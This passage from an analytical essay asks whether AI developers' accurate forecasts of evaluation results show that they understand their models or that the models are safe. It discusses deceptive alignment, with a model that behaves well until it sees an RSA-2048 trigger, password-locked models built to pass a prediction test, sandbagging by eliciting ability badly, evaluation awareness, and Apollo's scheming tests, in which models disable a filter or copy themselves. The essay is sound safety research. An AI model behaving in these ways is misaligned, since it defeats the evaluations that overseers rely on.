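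OpenAI attributed most of the error in its calculator-hacking forecast to a difference in software. Correcting that difference is also legitimate, because forecasts made with the corrected software could still turn out wrong. OpenAI does not seem to have published a test of such forecasts.

Forecasters can better justify excluding a result if they wrote the rule for excluding it in advance. Soon after the 2023 forecasts closed, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code. A commenter on Steinhardt's post asked why that score did not count. Another replied that a rule from early 2022 prohibited calculators, since a program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers. But the second commenter conceded that the version of the question on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, may not have included the rule, so the exclusion could still be disputed.

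It can be hard to tell whether a vague prediction was wrong. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions that its author made in January in words instead of numbers. One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, she thought this prediction had clearly failed, but when she looked again she found the case more ambiguous. By contrast, her forecast of time horizons was a number, and it was clearly too low by early March.

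### Taking no visible action

Inaction is hard to document, because an organisation may have investigated a wrong prediction privately. OpenAI's technical report, for example, does not explain why GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest programming problems. The error probably did not matter much for safety, but an explanation would have been useful because people would normally expect easy problems to be the most predictable.

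Hypermind's forecasters showed little sign of learning from their first miss on MMLU. In July 2022, Steinhardt publicly noted that their median forecast for the following year was 72.5%, although he thought researchers could already reach 74.2% by combining two existing systems. The forecasts stayed open until August 14, and the result was again far above the predicted range. They did better on MATH, where the result fell within the fairly narrow range they had predicted.

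The easiest way for a developer to avoid an embarrassing miss is to never compare the forecast with the outcome. Outsiders then can't tell whether the developer found an error and ignored it or never checked. If the registration gave a date for publishing the comparison, outsiders could at least notice when the developer didn't publish it.

### What should a miss trigger?

Chan imagines a licensing system and considers what a regulator might do if a developer's predictions of new test results were little better than chance. The regulator could ask for more extensive testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block release or further training until the developer met certain conditions, such as doing well on another round of predictions. Chan suggests that the response should depend on how much harm the model could cause, and says more research is needed to establish when any of these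 options would be appropriate.

Blocking a release after any single miss would be too strict. Even a perfectly calibrated developer will miss one 90% range in ten on average, and with ten independent forecasts, it has a 65% chance of at least one miss. Four or more misses would be much more worrying, since a calibrated developer would have that many only about 1% of the time. But errors about one model tend to be correlated, so a regulator should treat the 1% figure as a rough guide.

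The regulator should also compare the developer with other forecasters. Chan suggests a control group of experts who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. If the developer does worse than this group, it probably doesn't understand its model well. If other forecasters make the same mistake, as most did on Cybench, the error is weak evidence about that developer in particular.

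Suppose a developer expected a model to score 62% on a hacking benchmark, prepared safeguards for that level of ability, and then measured 82%. The developer should reconsider those safeguards before releasing the model, even if nobody could have predicted the higher score. It should also check its forecasts for related abilities, which may be wrong for the same reason.

Chan raises the objection that a developer could run more tests instead of making predictions. If a wide range of tests all suggest that the model is safe, the developer may be justified in releasing it even if some results were surprising. This is reasonable for behaviour that the tests cover well. Surprises matter more when the developer has to extrapolate beyond them, because they show that its extrapolations have recently been wrong.

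### Penalties and incentives

Underestimating a dangerous ability usually does more harm than overestimating it. An overestimate may lead a developer to delay a harmless model or spend too much on safeguards, while an underestimate may lead it to release a dangerous one. This is a reason to penalise underestimates more heavily, but Chan points out that doing so can encourage developers to exaggerate. If only underestimates were penalised, a developer could avoid any penalty by forecasting a score of 100% on every test of dangerous abilities, and nobody would learn anything from its forecasts.

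Suppose a regulator instead charges four points for each percentage point by which the result exceeds the forecast, and one for each percentage point by which it falls short. Raising the forecast by a point saves the developer four points if the result is higher and costs it one if the result is lower. This is worth doing until there is only a one in five chance of a higher result. The developer's best forecast is therefore the score that it is 80% sure the model will not exceed. In general, with charges of a for underestimates and b for overestimates, the best forecast leaves this chance of a higher result:

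b / (a + b)

If b is zero, the chance is also zero, and the developer should forecast the maximum.

Penalizing forecasts moderately more for being too low than for being too high is not a problem, provided everyone knows that the forecast is a cautious upper limit and not a best guess. It is simpler to grade forecasts symmetrically, for example with the interval score, and be cautious when deciding on safeguards. A developer that honestly forecasts a score of 60% to 66% can still prepare safeguards for a model that scores 66% or more.

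Chan suggests two other remedies. A regulator could judge the reasoning behind a forecast, so that an inflated number with a vague justification would earn less credit than the same number with a good one. Steinhardt's review shows that this kind of grading is possible, although he graded only himself and had to guess how much each cause had contributed. A regulator could also look for developers that consistently overestimate. If a developer's forecasts are honest medians and the results are independent, there is only about a 5% chance that eight or more out of ten will be too high.

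None of these remedies prevents a developer from adjusting the result. A developer penalized for underestimating its model's hacking ability could elicit that ability badly to keep the measured score below the forecast. The penalty would then make the developer's safety evidence worse. An independent tester would be a better safeguard than any scoring rule.

### What safety frameworks assume about forecasts

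Several companies have safety frameworks, policies on when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. Many of these rely on finding precursor abilities, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones and leave time to prepare. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), the first versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework discussed this idea explicitly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy depended on it implicitly.

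This plan can fail if progress is faster than expected. In an invented example, a company believes a model would be dangerous if it scored 60 on a hacking benchmark, so it plans to install safeguards when a model reaches 40. It tests its models every six months. If scores rise by two points a month, the company will have ten months to install the safeguards before a model reaches 60. If they rise by five points a month, it will have only four, and its models could go from below 40 to above 60 between two tests. A precursor could also appear at the same time as the dangerous ability, or developers could find better algorithms that make a model more capable without extra computing power. Thorough tests of the finished model could still reveal a sudden new ability before anyone outside the company could misuse it.

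*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that AI developers should have to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. Developers assume, for example, that their forecasts are accurate enough to show what future models will be able to do, that the precursor abilities are necessary for the dangerous ones, and that the gap between them is large enough for the company to notice the precursors in time. If a company had declared these assumptions, a large underestimate would be a reason to defend them again and to test more often in the meantime. Without such a rule, a company can respond to the measured score but leave the testing schedule that relied on the failed forecast unchanged.

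## Does predictive success show that a model is safe, or only that it is understood?

A developer whose forecasts keep coming true probably knows something about its model. To treat this as evidence of safety, it has to argue from the cases it predicted to cases that nobody has tested. The argument needs four premises:

1. Whether a model is safe in use depends partly on how it behaves in situations that nobody tested.
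2. To judge those situations in advance, the developer has to understand the model.
3. If the developer can predict the results of new tests, it understands the model.
4. That understanding extends to the situations in which the model could do serious harm.

If all four premises are true, a developer with a good forecasting record deserves some trust when it says its model will behave well in dangerous situations. Without the last one, the record shows only that the developer understands the model in situations like the ones it tested.

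Most people agree that untested situations matter. Chan points out that users got around GPT-4's safeguards shortly after its release, despite extensive testing. Users discovered only after GPT-3's release that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step.

A random sample of ordinary requests is enough to estimate how often a model will fail on the rest, so judging untested situations may not always require understanding the model. Understanding matters more when the untested situations differ from the sample, as dangerous ones often do.

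Accurate forecasts are also imperfect evidence of understanding. Williams and colleagues describe predicting a model's behaviour before release as a natural benchmark for understanding it. But in their study of GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the forecast worked about as well as their simulation.

### Chan's prediction evaluation

Chan designed the prediction evaluation to measure how well a developer can generalise from its test results. In his example, a regulator has to approve a high-risk model before release:

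1. The developer submits its model and its own tests. The regulator uses these to build new tests, which cover the same kind of task with a wider variety of inputs.
2. The regulator puts the developer in a monitored environment where it can't run the new tests on the model.
3. The regulator describes the new tests in detail.
4. For each test, the regulator asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
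5. The developer hands in its predictions.
6. The regulator compares the predictions with what the model actually does.

The new tests can be more or less similar to the old ones. If the original tests covered some chemical weapons, the new ones could cover others or give the model extra tools such as web search. The regulator can also make the exercise harder by describing the tests only briefly or by limiting the developer's time, computing power or access to the model. Chan warns against making the limits so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model.

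Chan treats accuracy close to 50% as a sign of poor understanding. 50% is the right baseline only if the model succeeds about half the time. If the model fails 90% of the tests, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time. The regulator could avoid this problem by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, and by comparing the developer's score with the score of Chan's control group.

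The prediction evaluation partly answers Chan's own objection that a developer could just run more tests, because it includes new tests and adds predictions of their results. Suppose two developers each run ten new tests, and both models do well on all ten. One developer predicted every result, while the other expected five failures. The first developer has more reason to trust its expectations about situations it can't test. If it can test a situation, it should, because a direct result would usually be better evidence than its forecasting record.

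Chan also worries that accuracy may not vary much between developers or models. If everyone predicted every model badly, regulators would learn something important the first time but little from repeating the exercise.

### Hubinger's objection

A prediction evaluation can show whether understanding carries over from one set of tests to another, but not directly whether it carries over to a situation testers can't create. This limit is the basis of Hubinger's objection in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*.

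Hubinger is mainly worried about deceptively aligned models, which have goals of their own but behave well in tests so that nobody finds out. Such a model needs a way to distinguish a test from a real opportunity. Hubinger gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Finding the primes is extremely hard, but anyone who has them can check them with a single multiplication. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees the two primes. Testers who don't have the primes can't show them to the model, so no test will reveal what it does after seeing them.

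A real model would more likely look for ordinary signs of real use that testers find hard to fake. Hubinger argues in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that a model has an advantage here if it assumes it is being tested until it sees very strong evidence otherwise.

He also describes two ways to predict a model's behavior without understanding the model. One is to become very good at predicting text from the internet, since language models learn to imitate such text. The other is to train a similar model and see what it does. In follow-up comments, he adds that an evaluation of understanding should cover worst cases instead of averages. Someone who correctly predicts 999,999 replies out of a million has an almost perfect average, but the remaining reply could cause a catastrophe.

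The objection is weaker for predictions of ability. To find out whether a model can answer questions about biological weapons, a developer can train it on some of the questions and test it on the rest. If the model was deliberately giving wrong answers, the training should stop it, unless the model can influence how training changes it. Hubinger thinks that would be quite difficult. This method doesn't work as well when people can't write examples of the correct behaviour. The developer then has to let the model attempt the task and reward its successes, but if the model never tries, there are no successes to reward.

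A developer that can show its model is unable to cause a catastrophe doesn't need to predict whether the model would try. In 2023, Hubinger thought this argument was enough for most existing models, but expected it to fail as models became more capable.

### Does precise prediction require understanding?

In June 2023, Hubinger debated a proposal to ban powerful models whose developers could not predict their outputs. The government would give the developer hundreds of prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally", and the developer would have to state the probability that the model would assign to each likely next word. The developer could not run the model, or use any AI helper that it couldn't predict by the same standard.

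According to the proposal, a forecaster who knew the statistics of internet text could reduce the errors only to a certain level. To reduce them further, the forecaster would have to work out how the network produces its outputs, and would learn much of what matters about the model in the process.

Hubinger replied with the example of a superintelligent model that only pretends to predict text. The best forecast of its output is the best available prediction of the text. A forecaster can improve that prediction without learning anything about the model's real goal. The forecasts will be accurate as long as the model keeps pretending, and will fail when it sees an opportunity to act.

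The author still suspected that a model's exact probabilities would reveal something about its internal workings, but was unsure how much. The author also accepted that several mechanisms could produce the same outputs to within the permitted error, and withdrew the claim that passing the test would be enough to justify releasing a model.

Other commenters suggested ways to cheat. A developer could train a model to act stupid unless the prompt contained a secret password, which would make it easy to predict in the government's test, or train it to rely more on simple statistics about which words follow each other. An honest developer might be unable to pass the test. The author thought that even a tiny model with 6.3 million parameters was probably too hard to predict this precisely without a serious research effort. A standard strict enough to require understanding may therefore be impossible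 to meet, and developers could pass a looser one without much understanding.

In March 2024, the author stopped endorsing the proposal for a different reason: they no longer believed in deceptive alignment. Hubinger considered deceptive alignment quite likely. Someone who thinks it very unlikely will find accurate predictions more reassuring than Hubinger does.

Developers can also show that they understand a model by explaining it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes adding an "Understanding Basis" to a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This addition would make the argument's assumptions and simplifications explicit, so that reviewers could check whether they are consistent with each other and with other knowledge. A consistent explanation can still be wrong, so testing it with predictions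 would help.

### Unpredictability without deception

Our understanding of a model may not carry over to new situations, even if the model isn't hiding anything. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its goal is the best average outcome, and it has exact information on how each treatment affects the patients it has seen, 40% of whom have good blood pressure. A hospital then considers using it for patients who also take a drug that gives all of them good blood pressure.

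To predict the AI's choice, observers need to know how it thinks the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure improved. The researchers construct two sets of beliefs that agree about everything the AI has seen but disagree about how these patients would respond. The table gives the share of patients that the AI would expect to do well.

| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B | AI's choice |
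|---|---|---|---|
| Those it has seen, under either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | B |
| On the second drug, under one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% | B |
| On the second drug, under the other set | 80% | 40% | A |

Observers could correctly predict that the AI would prefer treatment B for any number of new groups like the original patients and still have no way to tell which treatment it would choose for people on the second drug.

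Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can sometimes rule out a choice the AI might make in a new setting. This is generally easier if the new condition was common in the cases they observed. If nearly all of the original patients had good blood pressure, for example, observers would know much more about how the AI would treat a group in which everyone had good blood pressure. The basic result assumes that the AI always makes the best choice according to its beliefs, and that these beliefs are correct for the original setting. Real models meet these assumptions only roughly, which probably makes them harder to predict.

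### How well do results carry over in practice?

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested models on 37 behaviours, in scenarios where behaving well has a downside, such as disappointing a user. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, so the paper suggests there is a general alignment factor, similar to general intelligence in people. This is some evidence for extrapolating from one tested behaviour to another, but weaker evidence for extrapolating to real use, because a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would also do well on all 37.

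Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, got a less encouraging result when it checked its own tests. In May 2024, it built precursor tests of two abilities a scheming model would need: reasoning about itself and reasoning about what others know. In one task, the model has to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter scrambles the word until the model notices and turns the filter off. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which a model discovers that its goal conflicts with its developers' goals and may, for example, try to copy itself to another computer.

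Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares 22 models' scores on precursor tests and scheming tests, with 100 attempts per model at every task. The precursor scores explained little of the variation in the scheming scores. The easy versions of the precursor tests were somewhat useful as predictors, but the hard versions were useless or misleading. Apollo also looked for thresholds on the precursor tests below which a model could be expected to score low on scheming. Many of the thresholds that would have been useful missed some models, and those that worked were often nearly trivial.

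Apollo attributes part of this to its hard precursor tests. Many of them depend on a single unusual insight, such as suspecting that something is altering one's own output, so even very capable models may score zero. The scheming tests also partly measure whether a model is willing to scheme. General ability correlated at 0.816 with the precursor scores but only 0.412 with the scheming scores. Squaring these correlations suggests that general ability accounts for about 67% of the variation in the precursor scores and 17% in the scheming scores. A developer could therefore know its model's capability quite precisely and still be unable to predict whether it will scheme.

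Apollo Research calls this a small piece of evidence and considers both sets of tests flawed. It didn't ask anyone to make forecasts, and someone who understood the flaws might have predicted the scheming scores better than a straight line did. But Apollo chose which comparisons to make after it knew all the results, so a real forecast in May 2024 could have been worse. Apollo recommends testing a dangerous ability directly where possible instead of relying on precursors, which supports Chan's suggestion that more tests may be better than predictions.

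*Measuring Predictability of Persona Evaluations* (2024), a study supervised by Hubinger, shows how easily someone can predict a model without understanding it. Ho asked nine language models whether they would say statements such as "It's important to be kind to others". The statements represented nine personas, including agreeable, risk-seeking and politically conservative. Ho predicted a model's answer to one statement from its answers to the statements closest in meaning. A separate program measured closeness on a scale where 1 means practically identical.

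The predicted answers correlated strongly with the real ones. When Ho excluded statements with a similarity above 0.9, the correlation fell by about 0.02 where it had been very high and by about 0.10 where it had been lower. With a limit of 0.8, it fell by about 0.20. Ho also tried predicting one model's answers from another's, as Hubinger had suggested a forecaster might. This worked best for two closely related models, with a correlation of 0.76, and poorly for many other pairs. Neither method requires knowing how the model produces its answers.

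Ho then put the words "Hitler mode:" before every question. Predictions based on the models' ordinary answers became poor for most models, and some were worse than useless, especially for agreeableness. The predictions stayed mostly accurate for personas that the prefix hardly affected. They became fairly accurate again when Ho based them on answers the models had already given in Hitler mode. A forecaster can therefore predict even strange behaviour after seeing enough examples of it, but those examples don't help with a situation the model has never been in.

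The average similarity to the nearest ordinary question fell from about 0.9 to 0.7, which was at least a warning sign. A forecaster could widen their ranges when a new prompt is unlike anything in the record. That wouldn't help if a deceptive model changed its behavior in response to a cue that the similarity measure did not capture.

The models in this study were mostly small, all are now old, and they only answered questions about themselves. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) challenges the assumption that such answers predict what a model will do when it can act, since it is unclear whether models can accurately describe their own behavior. So Ho's results support the claim that prediction is possible without understanding, but they provide little evidence about how predictable AI agents are.

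### What a successful prediction adds to a score

Using a test result as evidence that a model is safe assumes that the result carries over to the model's behaviour once people are using it. Developers often leave this assumption unstated, according to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026). Without it, models that behave very differently in use could have the same test record. The assumption can also fail for ordinary reasons, because behaviour in use depends on the software around the model, its users and its tasks, as well as on the model itself, as *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) notes.

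An invented example shows how a prediction could matter. Suppose a reader thinks the link has a 0.5 probability of holding. If it holds, a good score makes the model 0.98 likely to be safe, and a bad score makes it 0.02 likely. If the link fails, the score is irrelevant and the probability stays at 0.6, which is what the reader believed before the test. The overall probability is:

P(safe) = P(link) × P(safe if the link holds) + P(no link) × P(safe if it fails)

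After a good score, this is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.79. After a bad score, it is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.31.

Suppose the developer also made a prediction that came true, with a Bayes factor of 18 in favour of the link. The odds on the link rise from 1:1 to 18:1, which gives it a probability of about 0.95. The probability that the model is safe then rises to 0.96 after a good score and falls to 0.05 after a bad one. The table also shows two other possible outcomes.

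| Outcome of the prediction | Probability of the link | Safe, after a good score | Safe, after a bad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Success, with a factor of 2 for the link | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Success, with a factor of 18 for the link | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Failure, with a factor of 9.5 against the link | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

In this example, a successful prediction gives the score more weight, whether the score is good or bad. A failed prediction moves both probabilities back towards 0.6, because the reader has less reason to rely on the score.

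A factor of 18 is on the high side here. The forecast of 1.5% to 2.5% harmful replies supported the developer's theory of the benchmark by that factor, compared with an uninformed guess. To support the link between benchmark results and real use as strongly, a prediction would have to be 18 times as likely to succeed if the link holds as if it doesn't. Most benchmark forecasts don't meet this condition, because a developer can predict a benchmark equally well whether or not its results carry over to real use. Their factor is close to 1, so the probabilities hardly change. A developer could get a larger factor by using test results to predict behaviour in use, as OpenAI tried to do for GPT-5.4.

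Even then, the link could hold for ordinary conversations and fail for dangerous ones. If the prediction gives no evidence about the dangerous cases, the probabilities for those cases stay at 79% after a good score and 31% after a bad one. The developer might be 96% sure that the model behaves well in ordinary use, but it can be at most 79% sure that the model is safe overall, because a safe model has to behave well in both kinds of conversation.

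OpenAI's study contains a hint that the two kinds of case may differ. In its simulations, GPT-5.2 seldom mentioned that it might be in a test. When a reader of Williams and colleagues' forum post asked which situations prompted these mentions, and whether they were also the ones that matter for safety, a reply named unexpected events, such as tool errors, as one trigger. The study notes that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. So at least some of the situations that prompt a model to mention a test are also ones in which it is more likely to misbehave, and a low average rate of such mentions could hide this.

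### A dangerous result, predicted exactly

Suppose a developer predicts that its model will complete 70% to 74% of a set of tasks in planning a chemical attack, and the model completes 72%. The developer seems to understand this ability well, but the model is dangerous. The accurate prediction makes the result more worrying, because the result is harder to dismiss as a fluke or a faulty test.

A regulator that rewarded only accurate prediction would approve this model. A commenter pointed out that the proposal to ban unpredictable models, read literally, would likewise let a developer release a harmful model as long as the developer could reliably predict the harm. Any rule about predictions therefore needs a separate rule about which results are acceptable.

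Understanding the model could still help the developer make it safer. If the developer knows which requests succeed and why, it may be able to block them or remove the relevant training data. A comment under *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* suggests that fixing a failure only by removing data would be evidence of understanding, though retraining a frontier model to show this would be too expensive. The developer could also predict the score with its new safeguards in place. If it predicted a low score and was right, that result would be much more relevant to a decision about release.

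### A good result that nobody predicted

If the developer predicts a harmful-reply rate between 5.5% and 6.5% but measures 0.5%, the score is still evidence that the model is safe. In the invented example, a good score with a failed prediction raises the reader's probability of safety slightly, from 0.6 to 0.64. But the developer doesn't know why the score is so good and so has little basis for assuming that the model will behave as well elsewhere.

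Several explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions. If the grader is missing harmful replies, people who read 200 replies should find about 12 harmful ones instead of one. If the model saw the benchmark in training, its rate of harmful replies should return to about 6% on newly written prompts. If it recognised the test, the rate should rise when the prompts look like ordinary use. If the model has become safer, the rate should stay close to 0.5% in all three checks. The developer can register these predictions and run the checks before release.

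If these checks confirm the good result, the original surprise matters much less. But in practice, a developer may investigate a pleasant surprise less carefully than an unpleasant one.

### A deceptive model that is predictable in every test

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is deceptive. Suppose also that in every test, a deceptive version would give harmful replies at the same 2% rate as an honest one. A forecast that the rate will be between 1.5% and 2.5% is equally likely to succeed for both versions, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the probability of deception stays at 5%, even after a thousand successful forecasts.

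A successful prediction could even be weak evidence that a model is deceptive. An honest model makes occasional mistakes, while a skilled deceiver might make none in a test. If a forecast of a perfect record would come true for 99% of deceptive models but only 50% of honest ones, a success would raise the probability of deception from 5% to about 9%. But if deceptive models tend to slip up, as one of Anthropic's staff argued in defence of the Claude 4 assessment, they will be harder to predict than honest ones, and accurate forecasts will be some evidence of honesty.

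To distinguish the two kinds of model, a developer needs evidence that differs between them. It could monitor the model's written reasoning, but Williams and colleagues warned that future models might reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. Hubinger suggested in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that developers examine the model's internal workings throughout training to make sure it never becomes deceptive. But he conceded that nobody yet knew how to measure reliably whether a developer understood its model well enough to do this.
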